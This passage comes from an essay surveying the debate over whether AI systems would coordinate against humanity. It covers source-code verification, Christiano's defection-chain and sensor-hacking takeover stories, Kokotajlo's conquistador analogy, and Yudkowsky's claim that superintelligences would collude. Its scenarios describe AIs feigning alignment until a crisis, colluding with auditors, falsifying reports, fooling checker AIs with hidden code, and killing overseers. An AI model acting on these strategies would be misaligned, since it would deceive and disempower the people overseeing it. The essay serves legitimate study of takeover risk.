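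So if humans are as weak as the mice, AIs can leave them out of deals without any special way of trusting each other. Source-code reading matters more while humans are still strong enough to be worth dealing with. At that stage, two AIs might choose each other because they can check each other's code, even if humans, who can't check it, have more to offer. But the AIs would also be least likely to have mastered the technique then.

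### Whether AIs could read each other

An AI could show its partner an honest program while running a different one. FairBot's proof would then be valid but useless, because it would be about the wrong program. LaVictoire and colleagues assume that each player can read the other's real code. They acknowledge that this would be unusual even among artificial agents, and treat it as an extreme case that is a reasonable starting point.

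Dai had seen this difficulty in 2008, and thought it would be much easier to check a new AI during construction than to find out what an existing one was running. An existing AI could use the same method by rebuilding itself from scratch while the other watched, then giving all its property to the new version. But the watcher would also have to trust the chips, the building and its own cameras, and an AI capable enough to prove its honesty might also be able to fake the proof. The method works best between AIs of about equal ability. A much weaker AI would be in roughly the same position as humans, unable to tell a fair design from a swindle, so an alliance built this way might include only the few most capable AIs.

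An AI that shows its whole program takes a risk, because it also reveals the worst terms it would accept. If the telescope AI could read that its partner would settle for 81 points, it would have little reason to offer 180. An AI might therefore want to hide the part of its program that the other side most wants to see.

Jonathan Paulson raised a more basic objection in the 2023 post that asked why anyone should expect AIs to coordinate well. Merging by weights requires each AI to have a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, like the 3s and 1s in the table. Paulson thought it increasingly plausible that AIs would have nothing so explicit. Today's AIs learn their behavior in training, and nobody writes a list of goals into them that an engineer could copy and average. Paulson argued that saying such AIs could merge their utility functions is not much better than saying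 humans could merge theirs.

One reply was that an AI that keeps improving itself will probably end up with a stable, explicit statement of its values, because this would protect it from manipulation and gradual changes in what it wants. Another was that AIs don't need utility functions to merge. They could negotiate a compromise, as people do when they draw up a constitution, and build a successor to carry it out.

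The second reply avoids the problem of the missing numbers, but it requires the AIs to build an AI that reliably wants what they agreed on. On most accounts of takeover, AIs are misaligned precisely because humans don't know how to do that. Each AI would also have to be confident that the other hadn't secretly added anything to the new AI. A superintelligence might manage this, but AIs that were only slightly better engineers than humans would run some of the same risk in building a successor that humans ran in building them.

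The person who made these replies also suggested that AIs with simple values would merge more easily. A goal like "more paperclips" is easier to write down and check than a wish to see people flourish. If so, the AIs best at forming alliances might be those with the least interest in human welfare.

Paulson's best-known comparison was that two AIs reading each other's source code sounded like two humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. The ordinary source code of an AI built from a trained network is not very informative, because it mostly gives instructions for doing arithmetic with the weights. Whether the AI would keep a promise depends on what billions of those weights do together. FairBot would need a proof about their combined behavior, which is very different from reading "cooperate if" in the other program.

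Yudkowsky had once made an argument that supports Paulson here. In a passage that Hanson quoted on December 6, 2008, Yudkowsky considered two AIs that each see an apple for the first time and form their own concepts of it. Their thoughts "are effectively written in a different language". He was arguing that AIs of different designs would struggle to trade knowledge, so one could race ahead alone. But if they can't easily use each other's concept of an apple, they can't easily check each other's intentions either. Three days later, Yudkowsky predicted that AIs would have no trouble coordinating. The two statements are compatible if the difficulty is limited to an early stage and later AIs learn to read unfamiliar minds. In that case, AIs would for a time be powerful but unable to verify each other.

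An AI that couldn't tell how its partner would behave might try to get a copy of it and test the copy. Paulson expected AIs to find this hard for the same reasons humans do. A copy that suspected it was being tested could behave well until the test was over.

Others in the discussion thought that AIs might coordinate simply because they were so alike. Paulson had already pointed out that humans are even more alike and still often fail to cooperate. One commenter then proposed a harder case, in which billions of software copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, made by scanning his brain, decide that they ought to be in charge. Someone replied that the copies would probably not decide anything collectively, since cooperating even with a near-copy of oneself is not trivial, and that most would end up working for the people who had made them or worked with them most closely.

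Hanson had also doubted that AIs would be vastly better at coordination, and observed that even people with exactly the same values can coordinate badly. Defenders of the idea answered that, in practice, most of the difficulty of coordinating comes from differences in values, which a merger removes. They added that designers can try many more kinds of minds than evolution did, and will look for ones that coordinate well because this is such an advantage. The second point seems right, since companies do want AIs that work well together. But companies want them to work together on assigned tasks, and an AI could be excellent at that without being able to tell whether a competitor's AI would keep a secret promise.

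This ability may also improve gradually. Today's AIs cannot merge in Dai's sense, and they might learn to verify small promises long before they could safely hand everything they own to a successor, which would give people some warning. But the early agreements would probably be useful, such as contracts that two companies' AIs could check without lawyers, so the companies would have good commercial reasons to encourage them.

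## 2019–2021: Takeover by many AIs without a pact

AIs could still be dangerous together even if they can't check each other's promises. Between 2019 and 2021, Paul Christiano, who coauthored the FairBot paper, described two ways many separate AIs could take control of the world without any of them organizing the others. Daniel Kokotajlo argued from history that conquerors can win while fighting among themselves.

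### A chain of defections

Christiano published *What failure looks like* in March 2019 as an alternative to the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which one malicious AI surprises its makers and overpowers everyone. In the first part, people slowly lose control to AIs that pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime rather than actual crime. The second part is about AIs that seek influence. Christiano later thought the word "influence" was misleading, because some readers took it to mean persuasion, but he had meant it to include control of the military.

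The danger begins in training, which tries out a vast number of ways for an AI to think and act and keeps those that score well. An AI that wanted influence for its own purposes, and understood its situation, would score well too, because it would need good scores to be put to use. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such an AI. Far more goals would give an AI a reason to seek influence than would match what its makers intended. But training changes an AI gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goal before it was clever enough to benefit from pretending to have it. He thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if people tried hard to prevent it.

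At first these AIs behave well, since being useful and looking harmless is the best way to gain influence. Giving more power to the AIs that seem nicest only makes seeming nice a better strategy. A few will misjudge what they can get away with. An automated company might run off with the money, for example. People will correct such failures, perhaps so well that no medium-sized failure ever alarms them into doing more. As AIs become harder to outwit, people will need other AIs to monitor them, and training could make those AIs seek influence too.

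None of this requires AIs to cover for each other. A monitoring AI that wants influence has reason to report other AIs as long as doing so earns it more trust.

Then a shock occurs, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Some automated systems go wrong, which makes the disturbance worse and puts other systems in situations unlike any in their training, so they fail too. Frightened people add to the confusion. Up to this point, it could be an ordinary accident. The influence-seeking AIs then stop obeying, because they now have more to gain from controlling what is left after the catastrophe than from continuing to behave.

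The 2019 essay doesn't explain in detail why one AI's defection would encourage the next. Christiano (2023) was more explicit in a workshop talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. He argued that an AI that rebels alone while humans are in control will fail, because other AIs will oppose it or alert people. If the others rebel too, nobody is left to stop it, so trying to take over is a reasonable strategy for each AI only if the rest will also try. This is the stag hunt from the two-AI example with many more players, and Christiano compared it to a human revolt or coup.

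An example of such a chain has ten AIs, each of which will defect once it has seen a certain number of others do so. In normal times the most willing AI needs to see two others defect, the next needs three, and so on up to eleven, so none defects. Then a war weakens human oversight, and each AI needs one fewer companion than before. Still none defects, because even the most willing AI needs one other to go first. If the war gets slightly worse and the numbers fall by one again, the most willing AI defects without waiting. That is enough for the second, those two are enough for the third, and soon all ten have defected.

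The sociologist Mark Granovetter used similar numbers in 1978 to explain why one crowd riots while another, almost identical crowd doesn't. The chain is easy to break. If the second AI were loyal to humans, the first would defect alone, because the third defects only after two others have. And if all ten AIs had the same design and threshold, they would all behave until the shock was large enough, then all defect at once, which is a correlated failure rather than a chain.

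### Where the chain needs an agreement

Each AI in the chain acts on what others have done or seem about to do, so none has to make or believe a promise. Christiano suggested in the talk that AIs might also tell each other when a takeover looked likely to succeed, but this would only speed things up.

The chain depends on what humans can offer. As in the two-AI example, a large enough reward for stopping rebels could keep AIs on the human side, but only if they trusted humans to deliver it. Each defection in a spreading collapse makes humans less likely to deliver it. A reward that keeps AIs in line during normal times could therefore fail during a collapse, when humans need it most.

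The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different objection in the comments on the 2019 essay, arguing that the most influential AIs would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police one another. He added that the world might not recover if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, but that this doesn't make such coups likely. Wei Dai replied that AIs might expect to gain more, or gain it faster, by seizing human property in the confusion, or might fear that humans would eventually take their influence back. Dai also pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without especially strong means of coordinating.

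Ngo answered that the key question was whether a group of AIs that could cause a catastrophe and benefit from it could coordinate while other AIs opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. That seems right, and it limits what the chain can lead to without an agreement. Order might collapse without any planning, but the warlords who emerged from China's collapse spent years fighting each other, and AIs in that position could destroy much of what they had hoped to gain.

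Humans might also recover by dealing with the defectors one at a time. Another reader, who returned to the essay for examples to quote, found it too vague about how well the AIs would have to cooperate to prevent such a recovery, and came away thinking the scenario less likely than before. Carl Shulman, another researcher, imagined a partial takeover in which AIs seized power in the United States and China while Japan's AIs and robot army stayed under human control. A chain of defections that stopped at a border could have that result.

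Early defections might also alert people. One reader argued that each AI would be tempted to move before the others, so a collective betrayal would take a lot of coordination. Christiano's talk suggests one way that AIs could all wait without agreeing to. If people train AIs not to repeat small rebellions that fail, the AIs may learn to rebel only when they can do it on a scale that nobody can correct.

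### A takeover by AIs that want good reports

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), each AI tries to bring about results that people will judge to be good in hindsight, and none has hidden ambitions. Christiano wrote the story to explore what could go wrong even with such AIs.

The AIs work for companies, investors, armies and governments. They run factories, choose investments, design weapons and check each other's accounts, and they compete for customers, money and military advantage. Their work becomes too complicated to follow, so people judge the AIs by results. Many people find this frightening, but neither the United States nor China can stop alone without falling behind militarily.

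In one early scandal, an AI adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. In another, a factory's AI colludes with the auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report with no real revenue to match. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city on condition that they can corrupt its communications so that everything still looks fine. The last two involve deals, but each is a local fraud to get a good score, not an alliance against humanity.

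People respond by punishing fraud, installing more cameras and auditing the auditors. This works for some time, and life improves by every measure they have. But the AIs are learning to avoid anything that would lead to a bad report, and machines end up building and running the equipment that produces the reports. Eventually machines hack or destroy the sensors, seize the data centers and fill the records with good news. They stop or kill anyone who tries to interfere. The AIs have achieved their goal, and humans are dead or powerless.

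A reader asked whether the AIs were all on the same team, and whether they had coordinated to cut humans out. Christiano said they were not, and that they would be fighting all the time, though "mostly in very prosaic ways", such as the marketing AIs of McDonald's and Burger King competing for customers. But if many AIs preferred a future in which humans were deluded, he thought they would tend to bring it about. He had no strong view on whether they would coordinate explicitly.

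In this scenario, a shared interest can have much of the effect of an alliance. Once the AIs control the records, they no longer have to compete for good results. Two restaurant chains compete for the same customers, for example, but false records can show that both had their best year ever.

It's harder to see how they would get that far without helping each other. Another reader asked why an inspector AI couldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano replied that if an AI could demonstrate the danger in a way people understood, people would simply train some AIs to do so, and little conflict between AIs would be needed. The story assumes that the plan involves steps humans can't evaluate even when someone points out the possible dangers. People still have AIs that warn them but can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. Christiano called this one of the big ways the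 story was more pessimistic than what he expected to happen.

Timing is another difficulty. Christiano recognized that the story requires AIs to seize the sensors more or less all at once. If machines attacked the sensors in one city, working cameras elsewhere might record it, and every AI involved would get the bad report it was trying to avoid. AIs working for rival companies and armies would need a way to arrange the timing or a common signal to act on, and the story includes neither.

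He also described a variant in which each AI cares only about the data that reaches its own training. Each AI could then seize only the computers it runs on, which takes much less coordination. In another variant, AIs have unrelated goals and behave well only to get power later. The main story has no explicit conspiracy. But Christiano thought there was a pretty good chance that AIs would end up wanting something quite different from good reports, and in that case, he wrote, they "would conspire to disempower humans much earlier in the story". He returned to AI cooperation in a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky.

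### Conquerors who fought each other

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) concluded from three conquests of the early 1500s that disunity among AIs might not save humans even if it lasted throughout the takeover. Kokotajlo was partly answering a view, which he attributed to Grace and Christiano among others, that one party would need more power than everyone else combined to take over the world.

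Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men on an illegal expedition. While he was holding the Aztec emperor hostage, a Spanish force twice the size of his arrived to arrest him. He left 200 men to guard the emperor, defeated the new arrivals and added the survivors to his army. Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire with 168 soldiers, and the Spanish later fought each other in a civil war while putting down Inca rebellions. Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, captured Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival.

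Kokotajlo was astonished that the conquerors succeeded while "busy infighting and backstabbing each other", and asked why no local ruler had exploited their divisions. He thought part of the answer was that the conquerors had more diplomatic experience. He expected that AIs would also be good at coordinating, and could conquer the world even while competing fiercely with one another.

He also remarked in passing that the conquistadors were presumably "united in the ways that mattered", which is a significant concession. Cortés's rivals wanted his position and did not want to restore Aztec rule. The soldiers sent to arrest him could join him because they spoke his language and hoped for the same gold. Two AIs with different goals might have no such common ground, and one that defeated the other might not be able to recruit it.

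The conquerors also depended on local people. In the final attack on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies, whom the Spanish later betrayed. Kokotajlo inferred that AI might take over in a similar way, through a war between groups of humans in which one side relies on AI advisers that end up in charge. The danger is realistic, but people could reduce it by refusing such help, whereas Cortés's allies had little way of knowing what the Spanish would do next.

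*Cortes, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* extends the comparison to competing groups of AIs, whose rivalry could even lead them to attack sooner. A group grows stronger by waiting, but another group might strike first and take the resources that are easiest to seize.

### The European powers

In a comment on Dai's 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Kokotajlo compared AIs to the European nations, which fought each other constantly yet divided much of the world between them more or less peacefully. A Native American who made Hanson's argument, that the laws which kept peace among Europeans would also protect the tribe, "would have been disastrously wrong", he wrote. He expected AIs to compete and perhaps fight, but to find some way to leave humans out of their deals, as Europeans had often done to their native allies. Ruthenis's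 story of the tribe and the two colonizing nations has the same moral.

This is good evidence against assuming that a law between strong parties will protect a weak one. It is weaker evidence that AIs could take over without a pact, because the Europeans often had one. They negotiated rules for claiming African territory at a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885. During the Boxer Rebellion in China, one of Kokotajlo's examples, eight rival powers sent troops against the same enemy. European governments could also read each other's treaties, exchange ambassadors and punish broken promises, and the comparison doesn't explain how AIs would do the equivalent.

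Someone replied that these groups could coordinate against less coordinated people but could not make peace among themselves. By the end of 1917, all eight powers that had fought together in China were at war, on opposing sides. So AIs wouldn't need lasting peace with each other to take what humans have. But rivalry among the powers also helped some weaker countries survive. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave central Siam, now Thailand, as a buffer between their colonies, and Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion partly with European rifles. After two world wars exhausted the European powers, most of their colonies became independent within a few decades.

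Humans might not get a similar chance. Colonized peoples could outlast an empire because it needed their labor and usually left most of them alive. AIs with robots might not need human labor, and a war between AIs could be deadly for everyone nearby. Kokotajlo speculated that AI wars might be fairly bloodless, with the losing side surrendering quickly and keeping a smaller share of influence, but he was much less confident of this than of his main point.

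### What is left to prove

If Christiano's chain of defections is possible, the solidarity claim no longer depends on AIs being able to make binding promises to each other. They would need only a common reason to defect and a good guess about when others would do the same. They might defect even if humans could make them a better offer in normal times, because a collapse could make any human offer worthless. The 2021 story requires even less common purpose, because the same false reports would satisfy AIs that otherwise compete.

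But the chain also requires that many AIs be misaligned at the same time without being noticed, that too few loyal ones remain to interrupt the spread, and that people depend on AIs too heavily to recover. Christiano said in early 2023 that people would probably have been fine if every system trained with deep learning had turned on them at that moment. Unless the AIs can divide the world or live with constant fighting, they will need some kind of agreement after the takeover, even if they needed none before it.

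All of these accounts are arguments about the future, and historical examples can show only that some of the steps are possible among humans. Christiano has been fairly modest about his own account. He placed the 2021 story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations for how hard alignment was, how competently society responded and how badly things ended. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, he guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. In the 2023 talk, he put the probability of the outcomes he described at "tens of percent" and expected clear experimental evidence beforehand if the underlying problems were real. He has also linked the two parts of the 2019 essay more closely, saying that AIs seeking power would be the main way the slow loss of control became permanent.

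After readers stressed how much disease had helped the Spanish conquistadors, Kokotajlo briefly limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. In a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed. Disease matters less to the Portuguese case, but Afonso wanted only to hold ports and never tried to conquer whole empires.

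His view of who would be competing may have changed more. In 2025 he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, "basically 10 minds" would decide almost everything. Ten minds could still set off a chain of defections, but they could negotiate a deal much more easily than thousands could.

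## 2022–2025: Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences and the replies

Christiano's chain of defections needs no agreement between AIs. Yudkowsky returned to the idea that AIs would make agreements with each other in *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of more than forty numbered points about why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what a human mind can. In points 34 and 35, Yudkowsky states the solidarity claim outright, in a few sentences each, and people have argued over them since.

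### What the two points assert

In point 34, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity. He thinks the "natural and obvious equilibrium" is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". An equilibrium is an arrangement in which no party can do better by changing only its own behavior. His reason is that humans can't take part in the schemes superintelligences would use to coordinate, for example because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

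In point 35, he concludes that playing AIs against each other stops working once they can reason about what each other's code is likely to be. In his example, an AI that secretly wants staples designs microscopic machines, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the designs for danger. Even without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify the commitment, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design.

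For readers who distrust this kind of reasoning, Yudkowsky adds a simpler version. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design, which is the only message that passes between it and the checker. The superhuman checker can see that the new AI would divide the universe between the two of them. This resembles Dai's jointly built successor, except that one side writes the successor alone and the other only has to recognize it as fair.

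Yudkowsky's conclusion needs several premises, some of which he leaves unstated:

- Several superintelligences exist, and none can dominate the rest.
- None of them cares about human welfare.
- They get more by cooperating than by fighting each other.
- They can make agreements that each has reason to believe the others will keep.
- Humans can't join those agreements.
- Humans are too weak for the AIs to find it worthwhile to leave them something anyway.

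Yudkowsky assumes that there are several superintelligences. Much of the rest of his list argues that nobody knows how to give an AI a chosen goal, which supports the premise that none of them would care about people. It is easy to grant that they would gain from cooperating, since fighting wastes resources. The remaining premises are that the AIs would trust each other, that they would exclude humans, and that humans would be weak. He gives a reason only for the exclusion.

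Other points in the same list make the trust harder to explain. Yudkowsky calls the inside of a trained AI "giant inscrutable matrices" and its way of thinking utterly alien. An AI checking another AI's promise would have to read those matrices. He avoids a contradiction by limiting point 35 to minds well above the human level, and says that human-level intelligences could not verify the staple AI's commitment.

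### How much the AIs would gain

Greed explains little about why AIs would exclude humans, as an illustrative calculation with equal shares shows. If 20 AIs and humanity divide everything equally, each party gets 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the AIs leave humans out, each gets 1/20, or 5%, a gain of about a quarter of one percent of the total.

Even a small risk would cancel this gain. If leaving humans out carries a probability *r* that an AI ends up with nothing, the AI gains only if its expected share, (1 − *r*)/20, is more than 1/21, so *r* must be below 1/21. If humans could ruin the AIs' plans one time in 20, the AIs would do better to give them an equal share.

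Greed also doesn't explain why the AIs would exclude only humans. With humans gone, 19 of the AIs could expel the twentieth and raise their shares from 5% to about 5.3%, a slightly larger gain than they got from excluding humans. Each further expulsion would bring a larger gain, so greed alone would keep shrinking the alliance. In Yudkowsky's account, the twentieth AI is protected because it can enter an enforceable agreement with the others. The argument rests mainly on the claim that humans can't.

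Equal shares are also far from the present situation, in which people own nearly everything. If humans insisted on keeping 99% and 20 AIs split the remaining 1%, each AI would have 0.05% and could get 100 times as much by joining the others in taking everything. The small gain in the first calculation applies only if humanity would settle for a modest share and could convince the AIs that it would keep to the deal.

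### Whether AIs could do this soon enough

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed with point 34 but thought it would not persuade anyone who wasn't already convinced and should probably have been longer. One of his readers asked what had convinced him. The reader suggested that if AI improved slowly, people would enforce laws and norms at every stage, and superintelligences would emerge in a world with established forms of cooperation that humans could still join.

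Someone else replied with a scenario in which AIs want things like paperclips but obey the law because they're too weak to win a fight. They take part in a thriving economy until one invents a weapon that can reliably kill all humans. If the weapon also works against rival AIs, the inventor takes over alone. Otherwise, it kills the humans and keeps trading or competing with the other AIs.

In another variant, the inventor has bound itself never to use such a weapon against anyone who can inspect its code, confirm the promise and show that they have made the same one, which other AIs can do but humans can't. Or there may be no new weapon, and the AIs together become stronger than humanity and agree to side with similarly smart agents against weaker ones. The person who proposed these cases didn't see how eight years under human law would change any of them, since the AIs could negotiate a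 new legal system to take effect once the humans were dead.

The answer is right that a weak AI's obedience is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave, but it barely addresses how the other AIs would react to the weapon. They would have watched one AI exterminate the owners of a great deal of property, and by Hanson's argument they should worry about who would be next. A verified promise not to attack each other would remove that worry, but only if AIs had learned by then how to verify one.

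Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, shared much of Yudkowsky's alarm and thought there was a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like a sudden coup. But he didn't expect reading each other's code to matter much when AIs first began to cooperate. He thought early AIs would be messy, so they would have to understand each other, and even themselves, by looking at behavior and using the same kinds of tools as people. He had coauthored the FairBot paper and didn't dismiss the theory, but he complained that Yudkowsky often identified something important in the long run and then asserted, without argument, that it mattered in the short run.

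Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky was conflating two claims: that AIs would want to cooperate with each other, and that people couldn't train AIs to act as checks on each other regardless of what the AIs wanted. The training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its score. Developers could continue until they had an AI that raised compelling objections to other AIs' proposals, even if an AI that wanted to conspire would have kept quiet. Yudkowsky's conclusion fails if either claim is false, although Christiano allowed that he might have misunderstood point 35. Christiano's alternative works only while people can tell a compelling objection from a weak one, which they no longer can in his own 2021 story.

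A critic of the idea that AIs will merge argued that people will probably hand control of the world to AIs that are only modestly better than humans at coordinating, so flawless cooperation among AIs won't be a problem while humans are still in charge. Even if that is right, people would still have to live with those AIs as they got better at coordinating.

### Cats, the Amish and opposing lawyers

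The investor and blogger Peter McCluskey wrote about both sides of the argument in July 2022. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, had published *Gaming the Future*, a hopeful book that predicted a variety of AIs would reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. In *Cooperation with and between AGI's*, McCluskey (2022) observed that the constitution works only because politicians' ability to collude is limited.

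AIs would probably have better tools for coordinating than humans do. McCluskey suggested that they could send each other their internal representation of an idea instead of reducing it to a word. In seconds, they could also finish negotiations that people never begin because they take too long, such as getting permission to use a copyrighted picture in a blog post. The AIs might keep each other in check and still form a government that humans could not check and that had little need for humans. McCluskey expected the truth to lie somewhere between Yudkowsky's view and Foresight's, and found it scary that he couldn't tell which was closer.

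He looked for cases in which one group cooperates much better than another. Cats do surprisingly well with humans, who feed them, pet them and often pay for their medical care. But owners and vets also cooperate to spay them, and cats have no way to influence that. The Amish, a Christian group that lives apart from much of modern life, can't build organizations as large as those around them. They still negotiate lower medical fees by promising not to sue, and the promise is credible because an Amish community will reliably expel anyone who starts a lawsuit.

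The medical fees are a useful counterexample to point 34. The hospital can trust the Amish without being able to read their minds, because it knows what happens to members who break the promise. Humans might make their promises to AIs believable in much the same way. But the Amish also live under courts that would punish a hospital for cheating them. Even so, McCluskey called their situation fairly tenuous, since they are thriving in North America but couldn't sustain their culture in Europe.

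McCluskey thought AIs at roughly human level were unlikely to cooperate closely enough to merge. Evolution selected humans heavily for the ability to understand each other, whereas developers will probably select AIs for other skills. He thought humans might keep enough bargaining power to get some of their values into whatever goal the AIs eventually shared, but he found this too hard to analyze to be reassuring.

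Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora and a member of OpenAI's board, asked Yudkowsky on Twitter for the strongest arguments against a world in which a balance of power between AIs kept the law enforceable. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences able to verify each other's intentions, or to build systems they all trusted, would form a natural coalition that excluded mammals, with "a balance of power among them, but not with us in it".

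D'Angelo replied that one could make a similar argument about lawyers. Prosecutors and defense lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other far more often than with any one citizen they represent, yet the system mostly works. Yudkowsky pointed out that all the lawyers together couldn't casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo thought they wouldn't want to even if they could, because it would go against their values and leave them worse off. Yudkowsky agreed that this was true of many lawyers, but said that nobody had solved the problem of building even one AI with such values. Without one, a coalition of AIs would have no reason of its own to protect people.

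The comparison is good evidence that shared expertise and frequent contact aren't enough to turn professionals against their clients. But judges oversee lawyers, and clients can dismiss them. People have similar power over AIs now, and the disagreement is largely about what happens if people lose it.

D'Angelo then asked why AIs would want to kill people. Yudkowsky gave three reasons: humans might build rival superintelligences, the AIs might boil the oceans by using them to cool enormous power plants and computers, or they might use the atoms in human bodies. D'Angelo thought it would be much easier to stop people from building AIs than to kill everyone. He said he might kill an ant that got into his house but wouldn't waste time on all the ants outside. This objection matters less to the solidarity claim than it might seem, because AIs that could permanently prevent humanity from building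 another AI would already have taken control.

Yudkowsky agreed that sparing people would take very few resources. An AI that placed any noticeable value on them could copy their minds as it killed their bodies, and run the copies on a computer the size of a basketball. But he argued that nobody knew how to build an AI that would want to do even that.

### Drexler: capable systems need not collude

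Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether highly capable AIs would form a coalition. He had argued in a 2019 report that people could readily avoid collusion among superintelligent "oracles", AIs that answer questions and don't act on their own, and he restated the case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

Drexler's reasons, as McCluskey quotes them, are mostly about how people would naturally use such systems. People would want answers from several different AIs, any of which could spoil a joint deception. They would give each AI only the information its task required, so it would know little about the general situation. And they would often use a fixed copy with no memory of earlier tasks, which could not build a relationship with a partner or punish one for cheating.

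Lack of memory is a weaker obstacle if the AI cares about the world outside the conversation. An AI that wanted staples could favor a plan that produced them long after it had forgotten the plan. Drexler answers that a system can be extremely capable without having such a goal. He argued in 2022 that intelligence is a property of systems, like skill at prediction or problem-solving, and that Yudkowsky and others mistakenly treat it as a kind of mind when they talk about superintelligences. Language models were his main example, since their developers had optimized them to predict text, not to achieve anything in the world. Companies have since trained such models to carry out long tasks as agents, which weakens the example.

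Yudkowsky replied that if 20 entities much smarter than you can all do better by cooperating, there is "a certain hubris" in imagining that you can get them to betray each other. Each could consider a range of minds that the others might have, estimate how likely they were to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate was high enough. In his view, the AIs would just be declining to make the choice that someone had hoped to force on them, which involves no mysterious strategy.

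Drexler did not consider this an argument against his proposal. He recalled Christiano's remark that worries about collusion had led people to dismiss many otherwise promising ideas. Dismissing them, he said, required "something like a theorem" rather than general statements about smart entities.

Yudkowsky said he didn't expect a formal proof, since some possible set of 20 superintelligences would include one that betrayed the rest, and another would cooperate with humanity. He thought the harder question was which kinds of AI people could produce by training before the world ended. This is a significant concession, because it turns an "obvious equilibrium" into a prediction about what training produces. But Drexler still has to show that companies would build the systems he describes. McCluskey thought Drexler's precautions were affordable but that a typical software developer wouldn't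 bother with them. He gave a 50% chance to the optimistic view that they would buy enough time to find a more stable solution.

Yudkowsky also accepted that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate and asked how they would stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler's answer was to use the weaker systems for engineering and planning and to build defenses that later AIs couldn't easily overcome.

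Another participant objected that AIs with random goals would have no more reason to cooperate with each other than with humans, because each would want the whole universe for itself. Yudkowsky answered that the AIs didn't need similar goals to cooperate, as long as their goals weren't exact opposites.

A calculation from the same discussion supports him. Suppose each AI values getting the universe at 1 and getting nothing at 0. Each gets 0 if humans switch both AIs off, but can expect 0.5 if the AIs kill the humans and toss a coin for the universe. They would be indifferent between these outcomes only if each hated the other's success as much as it valued its own, because the coin toss would then be worth half of 1 plus half of −1, which is 0.

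The objector replied that humans who still had some power would be just another player. Two AIs might join against humans, but one AI and the humans could equally well join against the other AI. Suppose any two of the three can defeat the third and divide 100 points. If the AIs agree on 50 each, humans can offer one of them 60 and keep 40. The AI left out can then offer the humans 50, and the bidding need never end, because whoever is left out can always offer one of the partners more. An alliance of AIs is stable in this game only if something stops the bidding, such as a binding agreement between the AIs or humans being too weak to make either AI a useful offer.

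### Ruthenis: who talks to whom more often

Ruthenis also suggested that the AIs would win the bidding because they would talk to each other much more. Ruthenis considered the arguments about code and decision theory plausible but unnecessary, and blamed them for making a simple danger sound far-fetched, but still explained one of them at length.

According to that argument, good reasoners become more alike as they improve, because there is a best way to choose what to do for any given goal and situation. A superintelligence could therefore predict another by examining its own reasoning, much as a person could predict an exact copy of themselves. Ruthenis compares the AIs to two criminals who know each other so well that they can give the police matching alibis without rehearsing. A third criminal, whom they know less well, tells a different story, which stands out as a lie even though nobody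 meant to betray him.

The criminals have an easier problem than the AIs, though, because both criminals want their stories to match, whereas AIs in a prisoner's dilemma would be tempted to cheat. Ruthenis argues in a footnote that if cheating were the better policy, every superintelligence would adopt it and all would lose, so each would recognize it as a bad policy and cooperate. This argument works only if each AI treats the others' choices as tied to its own, which is the part of the decision theory that skeptics reject.

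The simpler argument is about negotiation. Parties that talk often can make and answer many offers before a slower party makes its next one, and each exchange shifts the terms a little in favor of those who took part. For example, in the story of the tribe and the two colonizing nations, the nation that received the offer hints to its rival at one meeting that the tribe dislikes the rival. The hint wins the nation a small point but makes the rival more suspicious, so the trap that the tribe member proposed is worth less. After a few moves like this, the offer is worth little.

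The story is persuasive because neither nation sets out to cheat the tribe, but also because the tribe has little to sell except its knowledge of the land. Humans, by contrast, would begin with the computers, the factories and the power to switch AIs off. Another AI could offer more only by promising a share of what it hoped to own after a takeover, and talking faster wouldn't make that promise easier to believe. Ruthenis expects human offers to look trivial anyway, like two extra paperclips for an AI that is discussing how to divide the galaxy, but humans could deliver the paperclips today.

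Opposing lawyers are a test of this argument, because they talk to each other far more than to their clients. D'Angelo is right that the legal system mostly survives this contact. But the sociologist Abraham Blumberg argued in 1967 that American defense lawyers who depended on good relations with the court often steered clients into pleading guilty. Frequent contact may lead to worse terms for the absent party even when no one plans to ruin them.

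### A coalition around humans

A commenter told Ruthenis that the essay attacked a straw man. The commenter argued that misaligned AIs with random goals would also be misaligned with each other, but that AIs partly aligned with humans would have human welfare as a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. The misaligned AIs might then form a rival coalition, but only from necessity. The commenter compared the misaligned AIs to the Axis powers in the Second World War, who would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won, and the partly aligned AIs to the Allies, who rallied around democracy.

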